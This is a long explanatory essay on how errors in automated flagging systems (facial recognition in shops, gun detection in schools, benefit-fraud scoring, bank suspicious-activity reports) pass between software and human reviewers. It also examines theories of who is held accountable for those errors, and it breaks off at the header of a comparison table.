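The program produced only about one alert for every 130,000 scans, yet staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or 31%. Some of those may have been correct matches with people who left before staff could check, but the 31% rate still suggests that staff did not simply approve whatever the program sent them. If all nine misidentifications had passed the two-person check, fewer than one in 100 confirmed alerts would have been wrong. These numbers don't measure listing errors.

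The check did not always work. In April 2024 staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly told Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, that she was banned. Foodstuffs apologised and, like the British retailers, called the mistake human error.

An independent evaluation compared the trial shops with similar shops without the system, and estimated that facial recognition had reduced seriously harmful behaviour by 16%. Sainsbury's reports a much larger fall of 46%, but the two figures measure different things. The New Zealand estimate is more convincing because it used a comparison group, and crime can also fall for reasons unrelated to cameras. However, the estimate still relied on incidents recorded by staff, who may record more or fewer when they know they are part of a trial.

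Webster concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered scanning every visitor highly intrusive, but found that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. His approval applied only to the system Foodstuffs had tested, with its narrow lists and double checks. He also remained concerned about how accurately software developed overseas would recognise Māori and Pacific people.

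### Rite Aid's false alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had few of these safeguards. It used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, mostly without telling customers. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers.

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid collected tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of crimes or other misconduct. Many were poor-quality pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Depending on the instructions for the matched person, employees might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

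The software produced thousands of false matches. In one case it sent more than 900 alerts for the same person in five days, from over 130 shops in different parts of the country. Nobody could have visited all those shops, so nearly all the alerts must have been wrong. Anyone who compared alerts from different shops would have noticed the problem, but an employee in one shop would see only that the system had recognised a suspect.

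The FTC said that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, keep poor images off the list or monitor how often alerts were false. It also said the company did not properly train employees to understand that an alert might be wrong. In one shop, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

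Rite Aid disagreed with the FTC's allegations about facial recognition, which it said it had piloted in a limited number of shops. It settled the case, so no court ruled on whether the FTC's account was correct.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. If it later introduced another automated biometric system, it would have to test the system for accuracy and bias, train its staff, tell people when it added them to a list and investigate their complaints. It would also have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

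These conditions cover each stage of the process. Notifying people matters especially for listing errors, because often only the accused person knows the entry is false. If B&M had told Long about the allegation when it listed him, he could have asked for the video before anyone confronted him. But the FTC's remedy was never fully tested, because Rite Aid went out of business and closed its last shops in October 2025.

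### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

In the same month, a correct review of an alert failed to stop the response at an American school. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos and had put the empty packet in his pocket. The school used Omnilert software, which searches security camera images for guns.

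The accounts of the school, Omnilert and Allen give this sequence:

1. At about 7 p.m. the software flagged the crisp packet as a possible gun. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, agreed that it resembled a gun and sent it to the school district's safety team within seconds.
2. The safety team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert.
3. The principal, Katie Smith, had also received the alert and did not realise that the team had cancelled it. She told the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local police station for help.
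4. About 20 minutes after Allen had finished eating, by his account, eight police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon and later showed him the image that had caused the alert.

The software made the first mistake, and Omnilert's reviewers repeated it, perhaps because they were looking at the same ambiguous image. The district's safety team caught the error, but the process then failed between the team and the principal. Both had received the alert, and cancelling it did not stop the principal from acting on it.

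A second check is useful only if the enforcer has to wait for the result or learns about it in time. The argument against waiting is strong when the alert is for a suspected gun, because people could die if the response is delayed by even a minute. If a school chooses not to wait, a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including any police already on their way. Smith could also have called the safety team before contacting the officer, although she may have thought every second mattered.

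Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that the process had "functioned as intended", because people had quickly checked the image. It added that its involvement had ended when the district marked the alert as resolved. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended the system, saying it was supposed to raise an alert for people to look at. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each statement may be accurate about one part of the process, but taken together, they leave nobody responsible for the handover between the safety team and the principal.

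The immediate response was modest. The school offered counselling to the students involved, and local politicians called for a review of how the district handles alerts. Allen said he had begun waiting indoors after practice because he no longer felt safe eating a packet of crisps outside.

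## What happens when suspected fraud is flagged for others to pursue?

Unlike a suspected gun, suspected fraud seldom needs a response within seconds. The people who pursue it usually have time to ask for documents and hear the suspect's side, so they should catch more of a program's mistakes than shop or school staff can. But they often leave the suspect to find the evidence, or assume that somebody else has already checked.

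### Britain's housing-benefit reviews

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils administer it for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national benefits ministry. Since March 2020, DWP has sent each council a monthly file with a risk score for every claim, an estimate of how likely the claimant's circumstances are to have changed. Council staff review claims by checking the records, asking for new evidence and recalculating the payment.

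DWP justified the scheme with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" claims had the wrong payment. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that after three years of real use, the figure was only one in three. About 200,000 people had been reviewed and nothing wrong was found, at a cost of about £4.4 million, or £22 each. A wrong payment can also be an honest mistake, so not everyone in the remaining third was a fraudster.

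One correct flag in three is better than many programs in other fields achieve. The score's usefulness depends on how many errors councils would have found by picking claims at random. If 30% of random claims had the wrong payment, the score added almost nothing, but if only 10% did, it more than tripled the number of errors each reviewer found. But the pilot DWP relied on when it extended the scheme nationwide was clearly a poor guide to later results.

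A review costs the council little, but a claimant can lose their home because of it. In *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, Test Valley Borough Council tells residents that being selected does not mean it suspects them of anything, but that it will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month. A person who is ill or misses the letter can therefore lose money even though no one has found an error in their claim.

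Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* describes a woman whose council asked for proof of income and more than a year of benefit calculations. When she did not provide them, the council ended her Housing Benefit, and she built up over £20,000 in rent arrears. The council agreed to pay her £19,000 only after she began a legal challenge. Her lawyers suspect that DWP's algorithm prompted the review but have not established this.

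Councils no longer have to follow the scores. Most working-age claimants have moved to Universal Credit, and the ordinary claims that remain come mainly from pensioners. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) gives this as the reason for letting councils choose the order of their reviews, and sets out funding for 368,104. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils must review nearly all standard pension-age claims, again in any order. They also receive an extra £2.68 per review, partly so they can tell claimants the result even when nothing has changed.

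If everyone gets a review, a wrong score matters much less, although many more people whose payments are correct have to prove it. The new arrangement also makes the score harder to evaluate. DWP still sends the scores, and it tells councils to record these reviews as "High Risk Score" referrals even if the council picked the claim for another reason. A precision figure calculated from those records would partly reflect the judgement of council staff.

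DWP still uses risk scores for other benefits. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that one model profiled about a million people in a year in connection with Universal Credit advance payments.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, a program called MiDAS did more than choose cases for review. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used it to find people guilty of fraud and impose penalties. Staff took part in some cases and not in others, and the state later reviewed both kinds. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

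| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, followed by referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had earlier reported a 93% error rate, but that figure came from a review of only some of the cases.

Few organisations have published separate error rates for decisions made with and without a person. The gap of 41 percentage points here suggests that the investigators helped, but doesn't prove it, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If it sent them the cases with stronger evidence, their findings would have held up better even if they had approved every one. The state also doesn't say how much the investigators did, only that it referred cases to them for "further review or action".

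The state withdrew nearly half of the findings that had passed through an investigator (second row), which is bad news for anyone who relies on human review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter.

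Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that looks like $500 a week, including the eight weeks when she said she had no work. An investigator who accepts the average will repeat the program's mistake, however carefully he reads the file. To find it, he has to ask the employer which weeks she worked.

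Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the decisive information had reached the agency after its original decision, but nobody had taken it into account. The agency could have corrected these mistakes by calling the claimant or rechecking the file.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had still been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A program can detect an overpayment by comparing two sets of records, but the records rarely show whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. The agency also reversed cases based on averaged wages when employers would not supply weekly figures, so it may have cleared some people who had committed fraud.

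Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal, and the other 62,784 findings stood until the state reopened them. The state then began refunding more than $20.8 million. It had stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a legal agreement that made the reforms binding. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later gave Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

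### Banks that report too much

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and other crimes and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software checks payments against rules or scores them with a model. It might send an alert about a customer who makes several cash deposits of $9,500, just below the $10,000 threshold for a separate report on cash. An analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or writes a *suspicious activity report*. The report goes into a database that police and other agencies can search.

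*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, shows how many alerts the analysts discard. In 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, about one enquiry would have followed for every 625 alerts.

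The other 96% of reports may still have been accurate and useful, because an investigator can find a report in the database and use it without contacting the bank. The survey also comes from an industry that wants less work. But nobody can give a much better figure, because GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports were helpful, and the analysts can't learn from their mistakes.

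Bank filings seem to be more useful for adding detail to a case than for finding new suspects. More than 87% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing, according to ABA Banking Journal. But banks also file about 20 million routine reports on large cash transactions a year, so many people under investigation will have a filing of some kind. Newsworthyish's *The Business of Getting Paid* cites later figures from the same branch in which 89% of investigations had a linked filing, but only about 12% had started with one. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by not publishing all the data needed to judge the system.

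Banks have good reason to report too much. Federal law protects them from customer lawsuits over reports, while regulators may have to take formal action against a bank whose monitoring is weak, as GAO notes. Suppose a report costs $200 in staff time, and failing to report a real crime costs the bank $1 million on average. Filing then costs less than not filing whenever the chance of a crime is above one in 5,000, so the bank would break even if it reported 4,999 innocent customers for every criminal.

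Regulators' reviews of the reports do little to correct this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, regulators assess quality mainly when the reports are filed, by whether they are clear and complete. A well-written account of an innocent payment would pass. A former tax investigator writing for the law firm Adams and Reese recalls that many reports were based largely on cash activity, despite the effort banks had put into them.

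A bank may keep handling the money after it files a report. Experts quoted by BuzzFeed News consider this a loophole, since the bank can go on earning fees from a customer it has reported as suspicious. The sources for the outlet's 2020 investigation also claimed that nobody reads most of the reports.

Customers cannot correct a mistaken report, because the law forbids banks from telling them about it. Although a report is not a finding of guilt, as the Bank Policy Institute stresses, a bank may close an account because of one, and the customer may never learn why. A police officer who searches the database years later will see the accusation without the customer's explanation.

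Banks and other financial businesses filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, about 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). In October 2025 regulators clarified what banks have to document when they decide not to file, as FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* notes. This could reduce needless reports if analysts have been filing because it was easier than justifying a decision not to. AI agents may have the opposite effect by making each report easier to write. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects them to produce more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer".

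### Rewards for finding fraud in public data

In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published data on spending by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so that outsiders could search it for fraud. Anyone with an AI model can now look for clinics that bill unusually large amounts.

Unusual billing is a reason to ask questions, but spending totals don't show the cause. A clinic that bills ten times the average for a treatment may be inventing patients. It may also be the only specialist centre in the region, or several doctors may bill under one number. An investigator could check the patients' records, which members of the public can't see. People who post the clinic's name online without that check risk accusing an honest provider, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

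People who want a reward have to go to court. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the federal government's behalf for defrauding the government. The case starts in secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower gets nothing if the claim fails. If it succeeds, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not.

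The traditional whistleblower is an employee who has seen the fraud. Some companies now look for cases in public data, with no inside knowledge. They have a better reason to be accurate than a bank has, because they lose the cost of preparing every failed claim. But they can profit even if most of their claims fail. If a case costs $50,000 to prepare and a win would bring in $1 million, it is worth filing with any chance of success above 5%. If AI reduces the cost to $5,000, any chance above 0.5% is enough. The accused company may spend far more than that on its defense, and can usually recover its legal fees only if the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass.

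The courts are a stricter check on such claims than the reward is. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Integra Med Analytics, a data-analysis company, against Baylor Scott & White, a Texas hospital group. Integra had found that the group's hospitals recorded certain well-paid diagnoses much more often than other hospitals did. The judges held that these statistics were also consistent with a lawful explanation, that the group had followed new guidance on billing Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sooner than its competitors. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar suit by Integra against another hospital group the following year.

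Data searches have worked better where a public record directly contradicts what someone told the government. The Justice Department has settled several pandemic-loan cases brought by companies that run these searches, including cases in which the borrower was too large to qualify. Checking a borrower's size requires much less guesswork than deciding whether a patient was as ill as the hospital recorded. But a settlement pays the whistleblower without a court deciding whether the accusation was true, so the number of successful claims is not a reliable measure of accuracy.

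People who search the Medicaid data for fraud face another obstacle if they sue. Courts generally dismiss whistleblower suits based on allegations already made public in a federal report or the news, unless the person suing has independent knowledge to add. A nurse who recognises her employer's false bills in the data could probably meet that condition more easily than an outsider who has only the data.

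### A face match in a bank-fraud case

Someone used fake identity documents to commit a series of bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, in 2025. Police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and said she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail.

The case began in West Fargo, a neighbouring city with its own police force. Officers there ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches billions of pictures from the internet. The service returned a social media picture of Lipps as a possible lead.

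That search could not identify the thief, because a criminal can put anyone's face on a fake card. Even a perfect match would have shown only whose picture it was. The banks' cameras had filmed the woman who used the card. *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo also submitted those images for a search. According to Lipps's lawsuit, the woman on film had a build, face and tattoos different from Lipps's.

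Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, a CNN report, and the other accounts of the case make it possible to trace what each agency relied on:

| Who | What they did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo police | Found a possible lead and shared it with Fargo | A photograph on a fake identity card |
| Fargo police | Sought a warrant | West Fargo's lead, and other steps that they have not explained |
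| North Dakota judge | Signed a nationwide warrant on 1 July 2025 | The documents from Fargo |
| Officers in Tennessee | Arrested Lipps on 14 July | The warrant |

West Fargo's police did not charge Lipps, and told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the fraud in their own city. The force that knew most about the match therefore treated it as a lead, while Fargo used it to seek an arrest. A judge had signed the warrant by the time officers in Tennessee saw it, and those officers had no reason to know that the case had started with a picture on a fake card.

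Her long detention had several causes. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In October, officials took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department that it was holding someone the department wanted.

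Lipps's lawyer in Fargo obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors told the detective about this evidence on 12 December, and Lipps was free on Christmas Eve. Fargo police could have looked for such records before they asked for a warrant, since they knew she lived in another state.

Zibolski initially defended the investigation. WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* quotes him as saying that wrongful arrests sometimes happen. On 24 March 2026 he acknowledged errors and apologised for the damage to public trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His successor told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete".

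Fargo's new rules address the handover between the two forces. Commanders must approve and track each use of facial recognition, and detectives may use only state or federal services, not another department's system, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). A state service might have questioned the use of a photograph from a fake card. Even so, any match would have been only a lead, which a detective would have needed to check against evidence of where the suspect was. The ACLU of Georgia counts Lipps's case among more than a dozen U.S. wrongful arrests that followed a face match.

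In September 2026 Lipps, who had by then lost her home and her car, sued the city of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who had requested the warrant, for $10 million. Her complaint says that Heck failed to investigate the lead properly and that the department neither trained nor supervised its officers in the use of such matches. It does not accuse Heck of running the search himself. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently.

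## Why does blame settle on some people and miss others?

Angela Lipps is suing one detective and the city he worked for. Her arrest also depended on a search company, a second police force, a judge and the officers who arrested her in Tennessee, and most of them could say they had relied on somebody else.

Being blamed is different from being accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a regulator, a manager or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

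By this definition, a company that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the figures and make it face consequences. A shop worker can be blamed in a press statement without anyone asking for her side. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his questions about who must explain, to whom and with what consequence apply equally well to a supermarket.

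### Many hands

The difficulty in Lipps's case is older than face matching. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Two common responses are to blame whoever is in charge and to blame the whole group, but Thompson objects that both distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge people by what they did and whether they could have done otherwise.

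Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as American regulators did with Rite Aid. It can start at the top and leave managers to deal with their staff. It can hold any member answerable for everything, which is rarely fair, or it can judge each person's own contribution, which is fairer but requires finding out who did what. Starting at the top is harder when a flag passes between organisations, because they have no common boss and a supermarket manager, for example, can't discipline a Facewatch reviewer.

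People in such chains also have excuses. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks that many of them fail:

- "Someone else would have done it." If this excused one person, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. A reviewer who passes a wrong flag can't escape blame because a colleague would have passed it too.
- "I didn't know." Executives don't have to foresee a particular mistake to be responsible for it. It is enough that they should have known mistakes of that kind were likely. A retailer that lets one worker put a customer on a watchlist unchecked should expect some false entries.
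- "I had no choice." This usually means that every option was unattractive. People are still responsible for choosing among the options they had. A moderator may have no time to investigate a post, but the manager who set the target could have allowed more.

Thompson rejects these excuses but accepts that a large failure can do more harm than its individual contributors could fairly answer for. He therefore proposes giving particular people the job of looking for faults in how an organisation works and getting them fixed. They would need enough independence to criticise the organisation and enough inside knowledge to see what was wrong. If they neglected that job, they would be to blame even for a disaster with many causes. Under this proposal, a named person at Meta would have had to explain why the alert about the Colombian police cartoon went unreviewed for a month.

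### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable. She identified four barriers, which she and her co-authors updated for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022):

| Barrier | How it can work in a flagging system |
|---|---|
| Many hands | The supplier builds on a model that another company trained, using data from a third |
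| "Bugs" | The supplier calls a wrong flag an unavoidable technical error |
| The computer as scapegoat | Staff say that "the system" accused the customer |
| Ownership without liability | The supplier profits from the software, but its terms of service disclaim responsibility for the results |

Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the injury, but it had no intentions.

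Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because a statistical program makes some mistakes even when nothing is broken. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its makers can say that any wrong diagnosis was one of the errors they expected. A supplier of flagging software can say the same about every innocent person the software flags.

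But an expected error is also an error somebody chose to accept. In the earlier example of a million people, a false flag rate of 1% produced 9,990 wrong flags. Nobody could have predicted who would be wrongly flagged, but whoever set the threshold could have estimated how many. That person can fairly be asked to justify the number and what happens to those people next.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

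The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks that in some cases nobody can fairly be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, the operator of a machine is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias also thinks society won't give up such machines.

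One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure, because it came from what the lift had learned in the building.

The obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. Matthias partly anticipates this in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate question from who is responsible for the particular failure. His critics think the manufacturer's responsibility is the question that matters. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility as they develop and adopt a technology.

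The reply is mostly convincing for flagging systems. A face-matching program with a fixed threshold is more predictable than a lift that keeps learning. A retailer that installs such a program can test it, learn roughly how often it is wrong and decide what staff should do about an alert. The retailer can be responsible for exposing customers to the risk of a false match without knowing which of them will suffer one.

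But the reply doesn't always identify someone to blame. A retailer might test the system carefully, train its staff well and still wrongly stop a customer. Nobody would have acted badly, but the retailer could still owe the customer compensation because it chose the system and benefits from it. Matthias himself points out that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

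He also considers having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He objects that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. In practice, organisations often add a checker who is not an expert.

### The nearest person

When an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea through several well-known accidents.

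At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators, misled by another reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made a serious mistake, but managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

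Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated planes. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, the only part of the system that can have failed is the pilot. Facewatch and Omnilert applied a similar standard when they said their systems had worked as intended in the cases of Byron Long and Taki Allen. If a supplier's responsibility ends when it sends a correct match or a reviewed image, someone else is responsible for every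 later mistake.

People may also have too little time to make a real decision. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes operators of American Patriot missiles who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training in a very complex system.

In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

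When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish suggests that the operators were mostly spared because they could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes. They also seem more likely when the operator appeared to have a chance to prevent the harm. The "no match" button on a Facewatch alert gives a shop worker that apparent chance, even when the mistake is in the watchlist and the worker can't see it.

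Elish chose her examples to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is.

### How observers divide the blame

Nissenbaum worried that people would blame the computer and excuse one another. Elish describes the reverse, in which people blame a person and excuse the computer. Experiments can test which happens by keeping the mistake the same and changing whether a person or a computer makes it.

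Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received far more blame, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the backup failing to intervene, the person received about 17 points more blame than the machine. Most of that gap came from leniency towards the machine. A machine in the main role received a blame score of 68 when its backup was also a machine but only 57 when its backup was a person, even though it drove the same way in both cases.

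A wrong flag that a reviewer approves is similar to the crash in which both drivers fail. If people react the same way, adding a reviewer could reduce the blame on the software even if the reviewer never catches an error.

The effect may be small, though. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. All the crashes were imaginary, and real news coverage would include details that could shift opinion in either direction.

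Newer studies suggest that the split depends on what role people think the machine had:

- In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked about bail decisions. Participants blamed an AI and a person to a similar degree for the same decision, but thought the person had more of a duty to justify it and to take care in future.
- In *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning devices in cars. Participants gave an AI-powered device a share of the responsibility, but not a simple mechanical one, although they regarded both as tools.
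- In a 2025 study of imaginary lawsuits by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

The radiology result is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to overrule software. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a correct flag looks worse than one who makes the same mistake as the software, so reviewers who want to avoid blame have a reason to agree with the software.

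### When several people could have checked

Blame after the event is only part of the problem. People may also check less carefully beforehand if they expect to share the responsibility.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others could help. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, which was a recording, seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Before the recording of the seizure ended, 85% of students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other witness and 31% of those who thought there were four others. Many who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset. Darley and Latané called the effect *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less duty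 to act, and expects less of the blame, when others could act too.

A victim with five witnesses may be about as likely to get help as a victim with one. If each of the five independently has a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), compared with 85% for a single witness.

Later research found limits to the effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined decades of experiments in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the chance that someone would help rose with the number of bystanders.

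A shop worker who gets a wrong flag is in a position closer to that of Darley and Latané's students than to that of bystanders at a street fight. Those bystanders can see the danger and one another, but a wrong flag is much less obvious, and the worker usually can't tell how carefully a remote reviewer looked at the match.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published the *volunteer's dilemma*, a model that shows how the same thing can happen among people who calculate correctly. Suppose several people receive a wrong flag, and a check by any one of them would prevent the harm. Whoever checks loses c, but if nobody checks, each person loses a larger amount, h. Each would prefer that somebody else did the checking.

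Call the chance that any one person doesn't check q, and the number of people n. Someone who checks loses c for certain. Someone who doesn't loses h only if the other n − 1 people don't check either, which has a probability of qⁿ⁻¹. People are willing to leave the decision to chance only if the two expected losses are equal:

c = h × qⁿ⁻¹

This gives q = (c ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (n − 1)). The chance that nobody checks is qⁿ, or (c ÷ h)^(n ÷ (n − 1)). If checking costs one fifth of the harm, the results are:

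| People who could check | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

With more people, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%.

The model assumes that everyone decides at the same time without talking, faces the same costs, cares equally about the harm and behaves in the same way, and that any check would catch the mistake. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the dilemma with groups of different sizes and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But contrary to its prediction, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers, because people's choices were more erratic than the model assumes.

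The least realistic assumption for flagging systems is that the checkers suffer the harm, which usually falls on the flagged person. Suppose a worker loses 1 by checking and a customer loses 5 from a mistake, but each worker feels only a quarter of the customer's loss, 1.25. With five workers, the chance that nobody checks is 76%, compared with 13% if each felt the whole loss. If they felt less than a fifth of it, none of them would have a reason to check. Possible consequences for the worker, the element Bovens insists on, can change this by making the worker share some of the customer's loss.

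Giving the job to one person also changes the result. If everyone knows it is her job, she can't expect anyone else to do it, and the others can safely leave it to her.

### Who erred, who took the blame and who paid

The table compares cases from earlier sections with the Uber crash. The last column applies Bovens's test.

| Case | Who erred | Who took the blame | Who paid | Who had to explain, and to whom |
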